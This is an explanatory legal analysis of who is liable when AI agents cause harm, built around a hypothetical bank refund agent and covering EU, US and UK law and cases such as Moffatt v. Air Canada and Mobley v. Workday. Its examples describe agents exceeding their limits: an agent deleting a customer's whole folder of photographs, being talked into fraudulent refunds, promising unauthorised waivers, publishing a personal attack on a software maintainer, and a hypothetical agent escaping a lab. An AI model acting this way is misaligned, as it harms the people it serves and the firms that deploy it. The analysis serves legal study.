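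### Why the bank cannot recover its £4,000

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The bank's £4,000 | No. The bank is a company and the loss is purely financial |
| The £300 fee that the agent promised to waive | No. The loss is purely financial |
| Physical injury or a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
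| Damage to a laptop that its owner uses for work and at home | Yes |
| Damage to a computer used only for business | No |
| Destruction of a person's private files | Yes |
| Destruction of files used partly for work | No |
| Discrimination or a breach of privacy, with no other damage | No |

The bank's claim fails on either of two grounds. The bank is not a natural person, and it suffered pure economic loss, meaning that it lost money without any injury or damage to property. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise concludes that a firm that markets an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

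There is a case for excluding the bank, which can negotiate with the vendor over price, testing and who pays for fraud, and can buy insurance. The exclusion is harder to defend for customers, who cannot negotiate. A refund agent is very unlikely to physically injure anyone, and nearly everything that could go wrong with it costs somebody money. In finance, then, the Directive covers the software but not most of the harm it is likely to do. Contract law and other rules may fill this scope gap.

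### If the agent destroys private files

In a different version of the case, the bank gives customers an online folder for receipts and personal papers and lets the refund agent work in it. A customer asks the agent to delete a duplicate receipt. The agent deletes the whole folder, including family photographs and scanned letters, and there is no backup. The customer pays a specialist €600 to recover some of the files.

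She is a natural person, the files were private and she has suffered a loss. The Directive covers all material losses that result from the destruction of data, so the €600 counts even though it is a financial loss. If the bank had restored the files for free, she might have had no material loss to compensate. National law determines whether she can also claim for her distress. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) describes compensation for lost or corrupted data as covering a form of pure financial loss, so the two can be hard to separate.

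Whether the Directive covers a file depends on what the file is used for. If she had kept invoices from a small translation business in the folder, the Directive would not cover them, even if she also used them for her household budget. The rule for physical property is more generous, since it excludes only things used exclusively for work.

### Three possible manufacturers

The vendor developed the agent, so it is a manufacturer. The company behind the language model made a component, and it is also liable if a defect in that component made the agent defective. A developer that publishes an open model outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a vendor that builds the same model into a paid agent is liable for the model's defects.

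The bank may also be a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who presents themselves as a product's maker by putting their own name or trademark on it. The bank's logo on the refund agent made no difference under the AI Act, but here it could make the bank strictly liable for the deleted photographs. The bank might reply that it offers a banking service and that the Directive does not apply to services as such. This argument has some merit, but the agent is still software with the bank's name on it. The argument would be weaker if the bank had built the agent itself, because the definition also includes those who develop a product for their own use.

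Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, also counts as its manufacturer. The test resembles the one in the AI Act but applies to products of every risk class. Where product safety law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. If the bank connected the agent to the customers' folders without the vendor's agreement, the change may well have met both conditions. If the vendor approved the connection, the change was within the vendor's control.

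If several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the customer can claim the full €600 from any one of them without working out which is most to blame. National law governs how they share the cost afterwards. This largely closes the allocation gap for an injured person whose loss is covered. If the responsible manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. It may be hard to say who imported a cloud service, but the bank would be an obvious candidate.

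### What makes an AI agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test does not measure usefulness, so an agent that is slow or forgets a customer's name is not defective in this sense.

When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the effect of other connected products, cybersecurity requirements and any ability to keep learning. The European Union adds in the recitals that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. A vendor therefore has a weak defence if it argues only that nobody told the agent to take the harmful action, such as deleting a folder. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" is also not enough to make an unsafe product safe.

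In the customer's case, a court would probably look at the controls around the language model. Ordinary software asks for confirmation before erasing a large folder, and usually keeps deleted files for a while. An agent with neither safeguard seems less safe than people may expect.

The case is harder if a fraudster tricked the agent into deleting the files. A third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability where the product was also defective, for example because of a security weakness. But somebody can trick any language model, and it would be odd to call them all defective for that reason alone. The public can still expect that one successful trick will not permanently destroy a person's photographs, even if it can't expect an agent to resist every trick.

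Software also differs from a bicycle because its manufacturer can update it after sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing security update within its control, and it keeps that control as long as it can send updates. If the model developer releases a new version and the vendor has agreed to receive new versions, the vendor is liable for what that version does and can't rely on an old test report.

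### How the customer would prove it

The customer must still prove defect, damage and causation, but the vendor has the logs, the instructions and the test results. All she saw was a folder disappear. The Directive addresses this imbalance in two stages.

First, she can ask the court for evidence. If she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can order the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form. For example, the vendor might have to turn a raw log of tool calls into a readable account of what the agent did.

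Secondly, the court can presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove. It must presume a defect if

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence,
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite the disclosure, the customer need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. In a claim about an AI system, she does not have to explain how the system works or why it is hard to understand. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

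This arrangement is weak when a vendor never kept logs, because a manufacturer has to disclose only what is at its disposal. The recitals give missing logs as an example of a broken safety rule, but only where the law required logging, and the AI Act does not require it for an agent that handles refunds. The customer would have to argue that deleting a whole folder was an obvious malfunction, which seems a good argument, or rely on the rule for hard cases.

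### The vendor's defences

Under the best-known defence, development risk, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was in its control could not have revealed the defect. What the vendor knew is irrelevant. This defence looks weak for AI agents, because it is well known in the industry that language models misread instructions and can be manipulated. Even if the wording that led to the deletion was new, the missing confirmation step was easy to find.

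The model developer has a better defence. The maker of a component is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product, and the developer can argue that the vendor chose to give the agent a deletion tool with no safeguard. So the vendor will probably have to pay in most such cases, perhaps together with the bank.

No contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the customer. Her compensation may fall if she was at fault, for instance by confirming the deletion without reading a clear warning. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the responsible manufacturer. The claim generally expires ten years after the product reached the market, although a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

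### Late national laws

Unlike the AI Act, the Directive requires each member state to transpose it into national law. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and many states are running late. Less than four months before it, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

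Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*), and the law takes effect on time. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November that would take effect on 1 January 2027. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

Until a country writes the directive into national law, a customer there generally cannot rely on it against a private company, although the country's courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Next week a bank customer in Frankfurt could have a clear claim for her photographs, while a customer of the same bank in Vienna would have to argue that older law covers software and data.

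Some national differences will remain even after every state has implemented the Directive. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the development-risk defence, while Germany will keep it with an exception for genetic engineering. Finland and Sweden have also proposed less demanding wording for the rule on hard cases. They may not be allowed to do this, because the Directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

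### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. It was not limited to the kinds of damage that product liability covers.

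The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members asked for the proposal to be revived. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

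Neither point fully addresses the problem. The new Product Liability Directive will soon put an AI system that injures someone or destroys private property in much the same legal position as the charger. The AI Act, however detailed, does not compensate victims. The withdrawal leaves people without help in proving fault for other kinds of harm, such as financial loss, loss of privacy or unequal treatment. For those, they have to rely on contracts and on 27 national systems of fault liability.

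Van Sparrentak makes a stronger argument that a new law should also cover testing and development. A manufacturer can escape liability under the Directive by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate about harm during testing. If an agent escaped from a developer's laboratory and damaged a stranger's files, the strict liability rules might not apply.

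The withdrawn proposal would have done little for the bank. The refund agent is not high-risk, so the proposal's disclosure rules would not have applied. The presumption of causation would have applied only if a court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The proposal also did not cover contract claims, and the bank's relationship with its vendor is contractual.

### Product or service in the United States

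In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Software has features of both products and services, and courts still disagree about whether it is a product. The answer decides which test applies. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that a defective product usually leads to strict liability, while harm from a service usually leads a court to ask whether the provider took reasonable care.

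The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of US law, defines a product as tangible personal property. Other things, such as electricity, also count if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Courts have been wary of extending this definition to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, though it suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that a tool for scoring the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law.

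The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. She also allowed claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) points to a related Texas case, *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, in which the strict liability and negligence claims also extend to Google as a technology provider.

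*Garcia* was an early ruling on whether the case could go forward, not a verdict, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Other courts may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. Its distinction still suits AI agents better than chatbots, because erasing a folder is neither an idea nor an expression. The promise to waive a £300 fee, however, consists entirely of words, so a product liability claim over it would be harder to bring.

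Gabison and Xian suggest that AI agents become more like services as they gain autonomy, which would make negligence a more suitable test, perhaps with vicarious liability for whoever uses the agent. They also report the opposite view, that providers should be strictly liable because users often cannot detect or correct a defect. Strict liability is more convincing for design flaws, because the first view would hold vendors to a lighter standard as their agents became harder for customers to control. Negligence makes more sense when a deployer recklessly gives a sound agent too much access.

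Legislation could settle whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify them as products and create a federal right to sue. Congress seems not to have passed it. California has adopted AB 316, which stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a complete excuse, and SB 53, which covers safety management at frontier developers. Yao observes that neither California law determines how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

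### The design-defect test

US law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, a category that fits software poorly because every copy is the same. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk. Design defects matter most for AI agents. To prove one in many states, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

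Courts often compare the cost of the alternative with the harm it would prevent. Suppose that a feature that keeps deleted files for thirty days would cost the vendor $20,000 a year. Customers ask the agent to delete something 50,000 times a year, it deletes the wrong thing once in every 1,000 requests, and each mistake costs a customer $600. The expected harm is

50,000 × 0.001 × $600 = $30,000

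a year. If the feature prevented nearly all of it, leaving it out would look unreasonable, even without counting the value of photographs that nobody can replace.

The test works less well on the language model itself. A claimant would have to show that the developer could have trained the model differently, at a reasonable cost, without making it worse at other tasks. Few people could prove that. Pointing to a missing cap, confirmation step or recycle bin is much easier, so claims over AI agents are likely to focus on the software the vendor wrote.

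None of this helps the bank recover its money. Most states have an economic loss rule, which generally keeps purely financial losses out of product liability and leaves them to contract law. Even the customer with the deleted folder might not recover, because US courts have disagreed about whether data is tangible property.

### The United Kingdom

Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the EU's 1985 directive into UK law. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, and it is uncertain whether this covers software used over the internet. The Law Commission of England and Wales began reviewing the Act in 2025, including how well it suits AI and other digital products.

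Unlike the rest of the UK, Northern Ireland has to implement the new EU Directive by 9 December 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Transposition Time*. A customer in Belfast could therefore have a right to compensation for deleted photographs when a customer in Liverpool may not.

### Negligence when control is divided

Where strict liability does not apply, claimants usually rely on negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

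Yao sees foreseeability as the main difficulty. A developer cannot predict which error a model will make in response to a new input, and a user cannot predict which steps an agent will take. Some scholars answer that it is enough to foresee the general kind of failure. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not show how to divide fault among several parties.

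This objection seems right for the refund agent. Anyone who gives an agent money to pay out can foresee that people will try to talk it into paying them, as they did in Anthropic's shop. It is harder to say who should have added the missing daily cap.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could argue |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How well the model resists manipulation | It did not know that a bank would let the model make payments |
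| Vendor | The agent's instructions, tools and tests | The bank set the limits, and the model changed after the tests |
| Bank | The agent's access, its limits and the monitoring | It relied on a specialist and could not inspect the model |

Each answer is at least partly reasonable. This is an allocation gap because a court can divide the damages between several careless parties only once it has evidence of what each one did, and the Directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions do not apply to a negligence claim.

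The same problem arose outside banking in February 2026, when a volunteer who maintains a piece of software reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after its proposed code was rejected. According to Yao, the agent's operator had reportedly given it wide freedom to contribute code and write blog posts, and had not read the article before it appeared. The operator did not ask for an attack, and the model's developer did not know about the dispute. But someone chose to let the agent publish without review, and that choice is easier to judge than the model's internal workings.

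Yao proposes using the interaction log to find where the agent departed from its assigned task. Where an agent changes its own intermediate goals or acts without confirming a step, Yao would draw partly on strict product liability. The deleted folder fits this description, because the customer asked for only one receipt to be deleted. The eight refunds fit it less well, because each was of a kind and size that the bank had authorised. Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers, under which an agent should check its constraints, disclose what it does not know, confirm important steps and keep proper logs. This would give courts a more definite test than "reasonable care", but it depends on logs that the defendant usually holds and that, for many agents, nobody is legally required to keep.

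Claims against the deploying firm may be simpler. Gabison and Xian apply negligent selection and negligent supervision, two existing forms of negligence, to AI agents. A customer whose files disappeared could argue that the bank had bought the agent without checking how it handled deletions, or had failed to monitor it. Her claim would be about the bank's own conduct, so how the language model works would matter much less.

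The bank's own negligence claim against the model developer, with which it has no contract, would probably fail even if the developer had been careless. English courts seldom allow negligence claims for pure economic loss unless the defendant took responsibility for protecting the claimant from it, and the American economic loss rule often has a similar effect.

That leaves the contract with the vendor. If it promises that the agent will detect repeated requests, or makes the vendor pay for fraud, the bank may recover some or all of the £4,000. Gabison and Xian expect providers and users to divide such risks by contract, but they add that legislators and courts must first make clear who is liable without a contract. If the contract has no such terms, or sets a low cap on the vendor's liability, the bank bears the loss unless somebody finds the fraudster.

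## When do an AI agent's acts bind the firm that deploys it?

The refund agent promised to waive the customer's £300 fee. She cannot rely on product liability, but if the agent's message counts as the bank's own promise, she may be able to hold the bank to it without showing that anything was defective. If a clerk had written the message, agency law would decide whether it counted as the bank's promise.

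The main American summary of agency law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. US courts often follow it, although it is not a statute, and English law is similar on most of the points discussed here. Under the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a legal agent. This rule makes little difference to contracts but matters a lot in tort.

### A legal agent must be a person

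Under § 1.01, agency arises when one person (the principal) shows that she wants another person to act on her behalf and under her control, and the other person agrees. They do not need a written contract. A bank that puts a clerk in charge of refunds becomes a principal, and the clerk becomes its legal agent.

Agency law also protects third parties, such as the bank's customers. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that without this protection, principals could keep profitable deals and disown bad ones, so nobody could safely deal with a legal agent.

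Section 1.04 of the Restatement defines a person as an individual, an organisation, a government body or another entity that can have legal rights and duties. A company meets this definition, so the vendor of the refund agent could be the bank's legal agent. The refund agent itself could not, because according to a comment on that section, a computer program cannot be a principal or a legal agent and is "at present" an instrumentality of whoever uses it. Powell notes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that animals and inanimate objects are also instrumentalities, and one case cited in the Restatement concerns a dog that a robber used as a weapon. Desai and Riedl also conclude that software cannot be a legal agent, but their reason is that agency requires both sides to consent and software cannot consent.

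Powell thinks that the words "at present" leave room for change, and that the drafters had in mind programs that follow fixed steps, not systems that cope with unexpected events. That describes most software in 2006 fairly well. But the exclusion depends on legal capacity, not skill. A refund agent that could handle every unexpected event still could not own money or answer a lawsuit.

### Which rules on authority need a person?

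A legal agent has actual authority to take an action if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it taken. Desai and Riedl describe an assistant whose boss tells him to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. He sends it by a courier that charges $150, although two others would have cost $100 and $75. He probably had implied authority to do so, because the matter was urgent and his boss had set no budget.

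This test depends on what the legal agent believed and whether that belief was reasonable. A court cannot establish what an AI agent believed in this sense. The law firm FKKS suggests that a user's commands and settings could show express authority, and that repeatedly letting an AI agent do a task could show implied authority. These facts are good evidence of what the deploying firm allowed, but using them alone replaces a test of the legal agent's understanding with one of the deploying firm's intentions.

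Apparent authority is much easier to apply. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. If a bank dismisses a clerk but lets her stay at the refund desk for the afternoon, her promises may still bind the bank because customers can't know that she has lost her job. Her own beliefs hardly matter. Although the rule is framed for human agents, the reason for it applies just as well to a program.

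Ratification depends mostly on what the principal knows and does. If a manager learns that the refund agent offered to waive a fee in return for a new savings deposit, and the bank knowingly keeps the deposit on those terms, the bank has in effect approved the offer.

| Rule in the Restatement | What a court examines | Does it need a person in the agent's place? |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the relationship (§ 1.01) | Whether both sides agreed | Yes |
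| Actual authority (§§ 2.01 and 2.02) | What the legal agent reasonably believed | Yes |
| Apparent authority (§ 2.03) | What the third party reasonably believed because of the principal | Its wording assumes one, but its reasons don't depend on it |
| Ratification (§ 4.01) | Whether the principal knowingly accepted the act | As for apparent authority |
| Employer's vicarious liability (§ 7.07) | Whether an employee committed a tort at work | Yes |

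A human agent also gives the third party someone else to sue. If a clerk makes a promise she had no power to make, the customer may have a claim against her personally. If a legal agent hides that it is acting for someone else, it becomes a party to the contract. An AI agent can't pay damages, so the customer needs a claim against a firm.

### The program's message is the firm's message

Contract law avoids most of these difficulties by treating the program as a tool through which the firm itself acts. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English court treated a car park's ticket machine as making the owner's offer to drivers. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had mistakenly reinstated. In a 2012 dispute over an automated flight booking, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the company using the computer makes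 the declaration, and that the declaration's meaning depends on how a human recipient could understand it.

American legislators then wrote the principle into statutes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999 is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to one, without a person reviewing it. The refund agent fits this definition. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form one with an individual. The drafters' commentary describes an electronic agent as a tool, so the Act does not make it a legal agent despite the name.

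Under the narrower rule in the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define when an action is legally attributable. UETA has only a general test, which attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act.

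The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Under this rule, a customer who was promised £50,000 over a £30 fee would not be able to rely on the promise. The Model Law has legal force only in countries that choose to enact it.

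Treating an AI agent as a tool can be stricter on the firm than agency law. A clerk can't create her own apparent authority by claiming that she may waive any fee, because the customer's belief has to come from the bank. But if the refund agent is a tool, its messages are the bank's own, so when it makes the same claim, the bank has made it. The bank's main remaining protections are the ordinary rule that a message means what a reasonable reader would take it to mean, and the law on mistakes.

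### When a machine makes or misses a mistake

A contract may be void or open to cancellation if one side made a serious mistake about its terms and the other side knew about the mistake. This rule is hard to apply when the other side is a program, because a program doesn't know anything in the sense the law requires. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used a program to keep its prices in line with the wider market. In April 2017, an oversight during a password change stopped the program from fetching outside prices, and most orders disappeared from the exchange. Quoine's software then began selling the assets of customers who seemed to owe too much. B2C2, a trading firm, had given its own program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. That was about 250 times the market rate, and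 the sales went through at about that price. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price in case his program ran short of data, not to exploit somebody's mistake. The majority therefore held that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling the trades. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

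The majority's approach suits programs that always respond in the same way to the same input, as the court said the programs in the case did. It suits the refund agent much less well, because the model developer, the vendor and the employee who wrote the bank's instructions all shaped the agent's behaviour, but none of them chose its reply to a particular customer.

Suppose a customer is owed £350 but types that she will accept £35 in full settlement, and the receipt in the same chat shows £350. A clerk would notice the slip, but the refund agent accepts, and no programmer had thought about such a case. If the court looks only for a programmer's knowledge, it may hold her to the £35, but if it asks what a reasonable person reading the chat would have realised, she can escape the settlement. The second approach, Mance's test, works better here because it doesn't require anyone to have known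 about the mistake at the time.

In the United States, UETA could also help her. It lets an individual who makes an error when dealing with a firm's electronic agent cancel the result if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the transaction. This rule does not protect the bank from its own program's mistakes.

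### Air Canada's chatbot

The most famous ruling on a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. He bought full-price tickets. The airline later refused him the reduction because its policy, stated on another page of its website, did not allow applications after travel.

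Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument a "remarkable submission". The argument was odd even for human representatives, because an airline can be liable for what they tell passengers. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that the passenger, Moffatt, had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

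He received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision binds no other court. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and did not enforce the chatbot's statement as a contract. That tort requires the claimant to show that the defendant carelessly said something untrue and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, but it did not examine how the airline had built or tested the chatbot.

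### In Mobley v. Workday, the alleged agent is the vendor

The alleged agent in *Mobley v. Workday* is Workday, a company that sells human resources software, although people often cite the case as one in which a court treated AI as a legal agent. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, applied for more than 100 jobs with firms that used Workday's screening tools, and all of them rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

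Federal laws against job discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, the federal district court for the Northern District of California held in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* that the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that Workday was such an agent. An employer cannot avoid liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring. The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it.

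Lin saw no meaningful difference between software and human decision-makers for this purpose. Law and the Workplace (2024), a legal blog, summarises her concern that employers could otherwise hand discriminatory decisions to software whose makers would escape liability. But she didn't treat every vendor as the employer's agent. A company that sells spreadsheet software doesn't become one just because an employer uses the software to sort workers by birthdate and remove those over forty. Workday, by contrast, had allegedly taken part in the decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

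Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends this result under the Restatement. The hardest point is control, since an employer can't inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise them as they run. Chang answers that the employer can still switch features off, audit the results, overrule individual decisions or end the contract, and that a principal keeps its right of control even if it doesn't use it. This argument is persuasive for the modest control that § 1.01 requires. Chang is less convincing in suggesting that much the same reasoning satisfies § 7.07, which defines an employee as an agent whose principal may control the "manner and means" of the work, because the power to switch off a supplier's product is much weaker than the power to direct how it works.

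California has adopted a similar definition. Under its rules from October 2025, an employer's agent includes any person who performs a traditional employer function on the employer's behalf, including through an automated decision system. The definition treats the person using the system, rather than the system itself, as the agent.

The case has grown since 2024. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join a nationwide age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that on 22 June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the newer claims, including one that the software screens out disabled people by using signs such as gaps in employment. Workday called the allegations false and said its tools do not make hiring decisions. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal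 immediately on the age claim, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group bringing age claims and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday in fact acted as an agent or whether its software discriminated.

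Workday's point about recruiters matters beyond class actions. The software looks more like a source of advice if recruiters seriously consider each recommendation, but Chang argues that the vendor is in effect making the decision if they almost never overrule it. The refund agent's vendor could be the bank's legal agent if it runs the refund desk for the bank, but it probably isn't if it only supplies software that the bank runs.

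Other recent cases do less to settle the question. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over a false answer that ChatGPT gave to a journalist, who recognised within about ninety minutes that it was false. Chang reads the case as one in which the user kept the power to decide. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked an AI shopping agent from customers' Amazon accounts, but that dispute concerns access to a website, not who is bound by the agent's promises.

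### Tort law looks for a careless person

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a bank clerk carelessly causes a loss for which the law allows a claim, the bank owes compensation, however carefully it hired, trained and supervised the clerk.

A program can't commit a tort, because it has no legal duties to break, so the bank can't be vicariously liable for what its AI agent does. Unless strict product liability covers the harm, the victim usually has to show that the bank itself was careless, for example in choosing, testing or monitoring the agent.

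Suppose the refund agent tells a customer that her money will arrive on Friday. She relies on this to pay her rent, but the money doesn't come and her landlord charges her £40. Assume that the bank owes her a duty of care over such statements, as Air Canada did to Moffatt. If a clerk had misread the screen, the customer would need to show only that a careful clerk would have read it correctly. With an AI agent, she must show that someone at the bank made an earlier mistake. The bank may answer that it tested the agent on 3,000 cases without a failure and checked its messages every week.

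If that was reasonable care, the customer bears the £40 loss, and a large bank could have many such customers each year even if its agent rarely makes mistakes. Clerks might make more mistakes, but the bank would have to pay for those caused by carelessness. Replacing clerks with an AI agent could therefore reduce the number of mistakes while shifting the losses from the bank to its customers. This is a scope gap in the rule on vicarious liability, and it gives firms a questionable reason to prefer software.

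The vendor is a legal person and can be careless, but its carelessness does not necessarily make the deploying firm liable. A firm is generally not vicariously liable for an independent contractor, and most software vendors look more like contractors than employees. The customer would need her own claim against the vendor, with which she has no contract.

In practice the gap may be smaller. The tribunal in *Moffatt* moved quickly from the wrong answer to a finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care. If other courts do the same, customers will rarely need to study a bank's testing records. But *Moffatt* was a small claim, and the airline provided little evidence. A bank with extensive test results and a good lawyer would be harder to beat.

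Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred any defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

AB 316 does not make a Californian bank liable for its AI agent as an employer is for an employee. The bank can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. For example, it can argue that it tested the agent properly and could not have foreseen the error. The customer must still prove carelessness if her claim depends on it. AB 316 would have blocked the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada, but most of the difference between a bank's liability for a clerk and its liability for an AI agent remains.

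### The £300 promise and the £500 limit

The bank will find it hard to deny that the waiver was its own promise. It put the refund agent in its own chat window, under its own name, to deal with fees. An honest customer could reasonably believe that a refund desk has the power to waive £300. The bank's terms do not allow the waiver, but banks sometimes make exceptions, so the terms alone do not make that belief unreasonable. The customer's position would be weaker if the chat had clearly told her that only a named department could waive this fee.

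Even if a clerk had made the promise, it might not bind the bank. In English law, a promise to give up a debt is generally not binding unless the other person gives something in return, and most US states have a similar rule. UETA doesn't change this, because it leaves a contract's terms to ordinary law. The customer would satisfy the rule if she had genuinely disputed the fee and dropped her complaint in exchange for the waiver. If she gave nothing in return but relied on the promise, for instance by spending the £300, a court may stop the bank from going back on it where that would be unfair.

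The waiver may also bind the bank under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015. What a trader writes to a consumer about a service can become a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account in a later decision about the service. Deciding to keep the account open because of the waiver might be enough. The customer could also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable and isn't limited to strict contract law. So the bank will probably have to honour the waiver if she relied on it. If she read the message and did nothing, the bank has a credible legal defence, but little commercial reason to use it.

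The £500 limit restricts what the agent can pay but not what it can promise. It could write "I have approved your refund of £700" before the payment tool rejects the transfer. An honest customer who was owed the money and could not see the limit would be in the same position as one dealing with a clerk whose manager had privately told her to stop at £500. A secret restriction does not defeat apparent authority, and there is no good reason to apply a different rule when the firm uses a program. A notice in the chat that refunds above £500 need a colleague's approval would change this, because the customer could no longer reasonably treat the agent's word as final.

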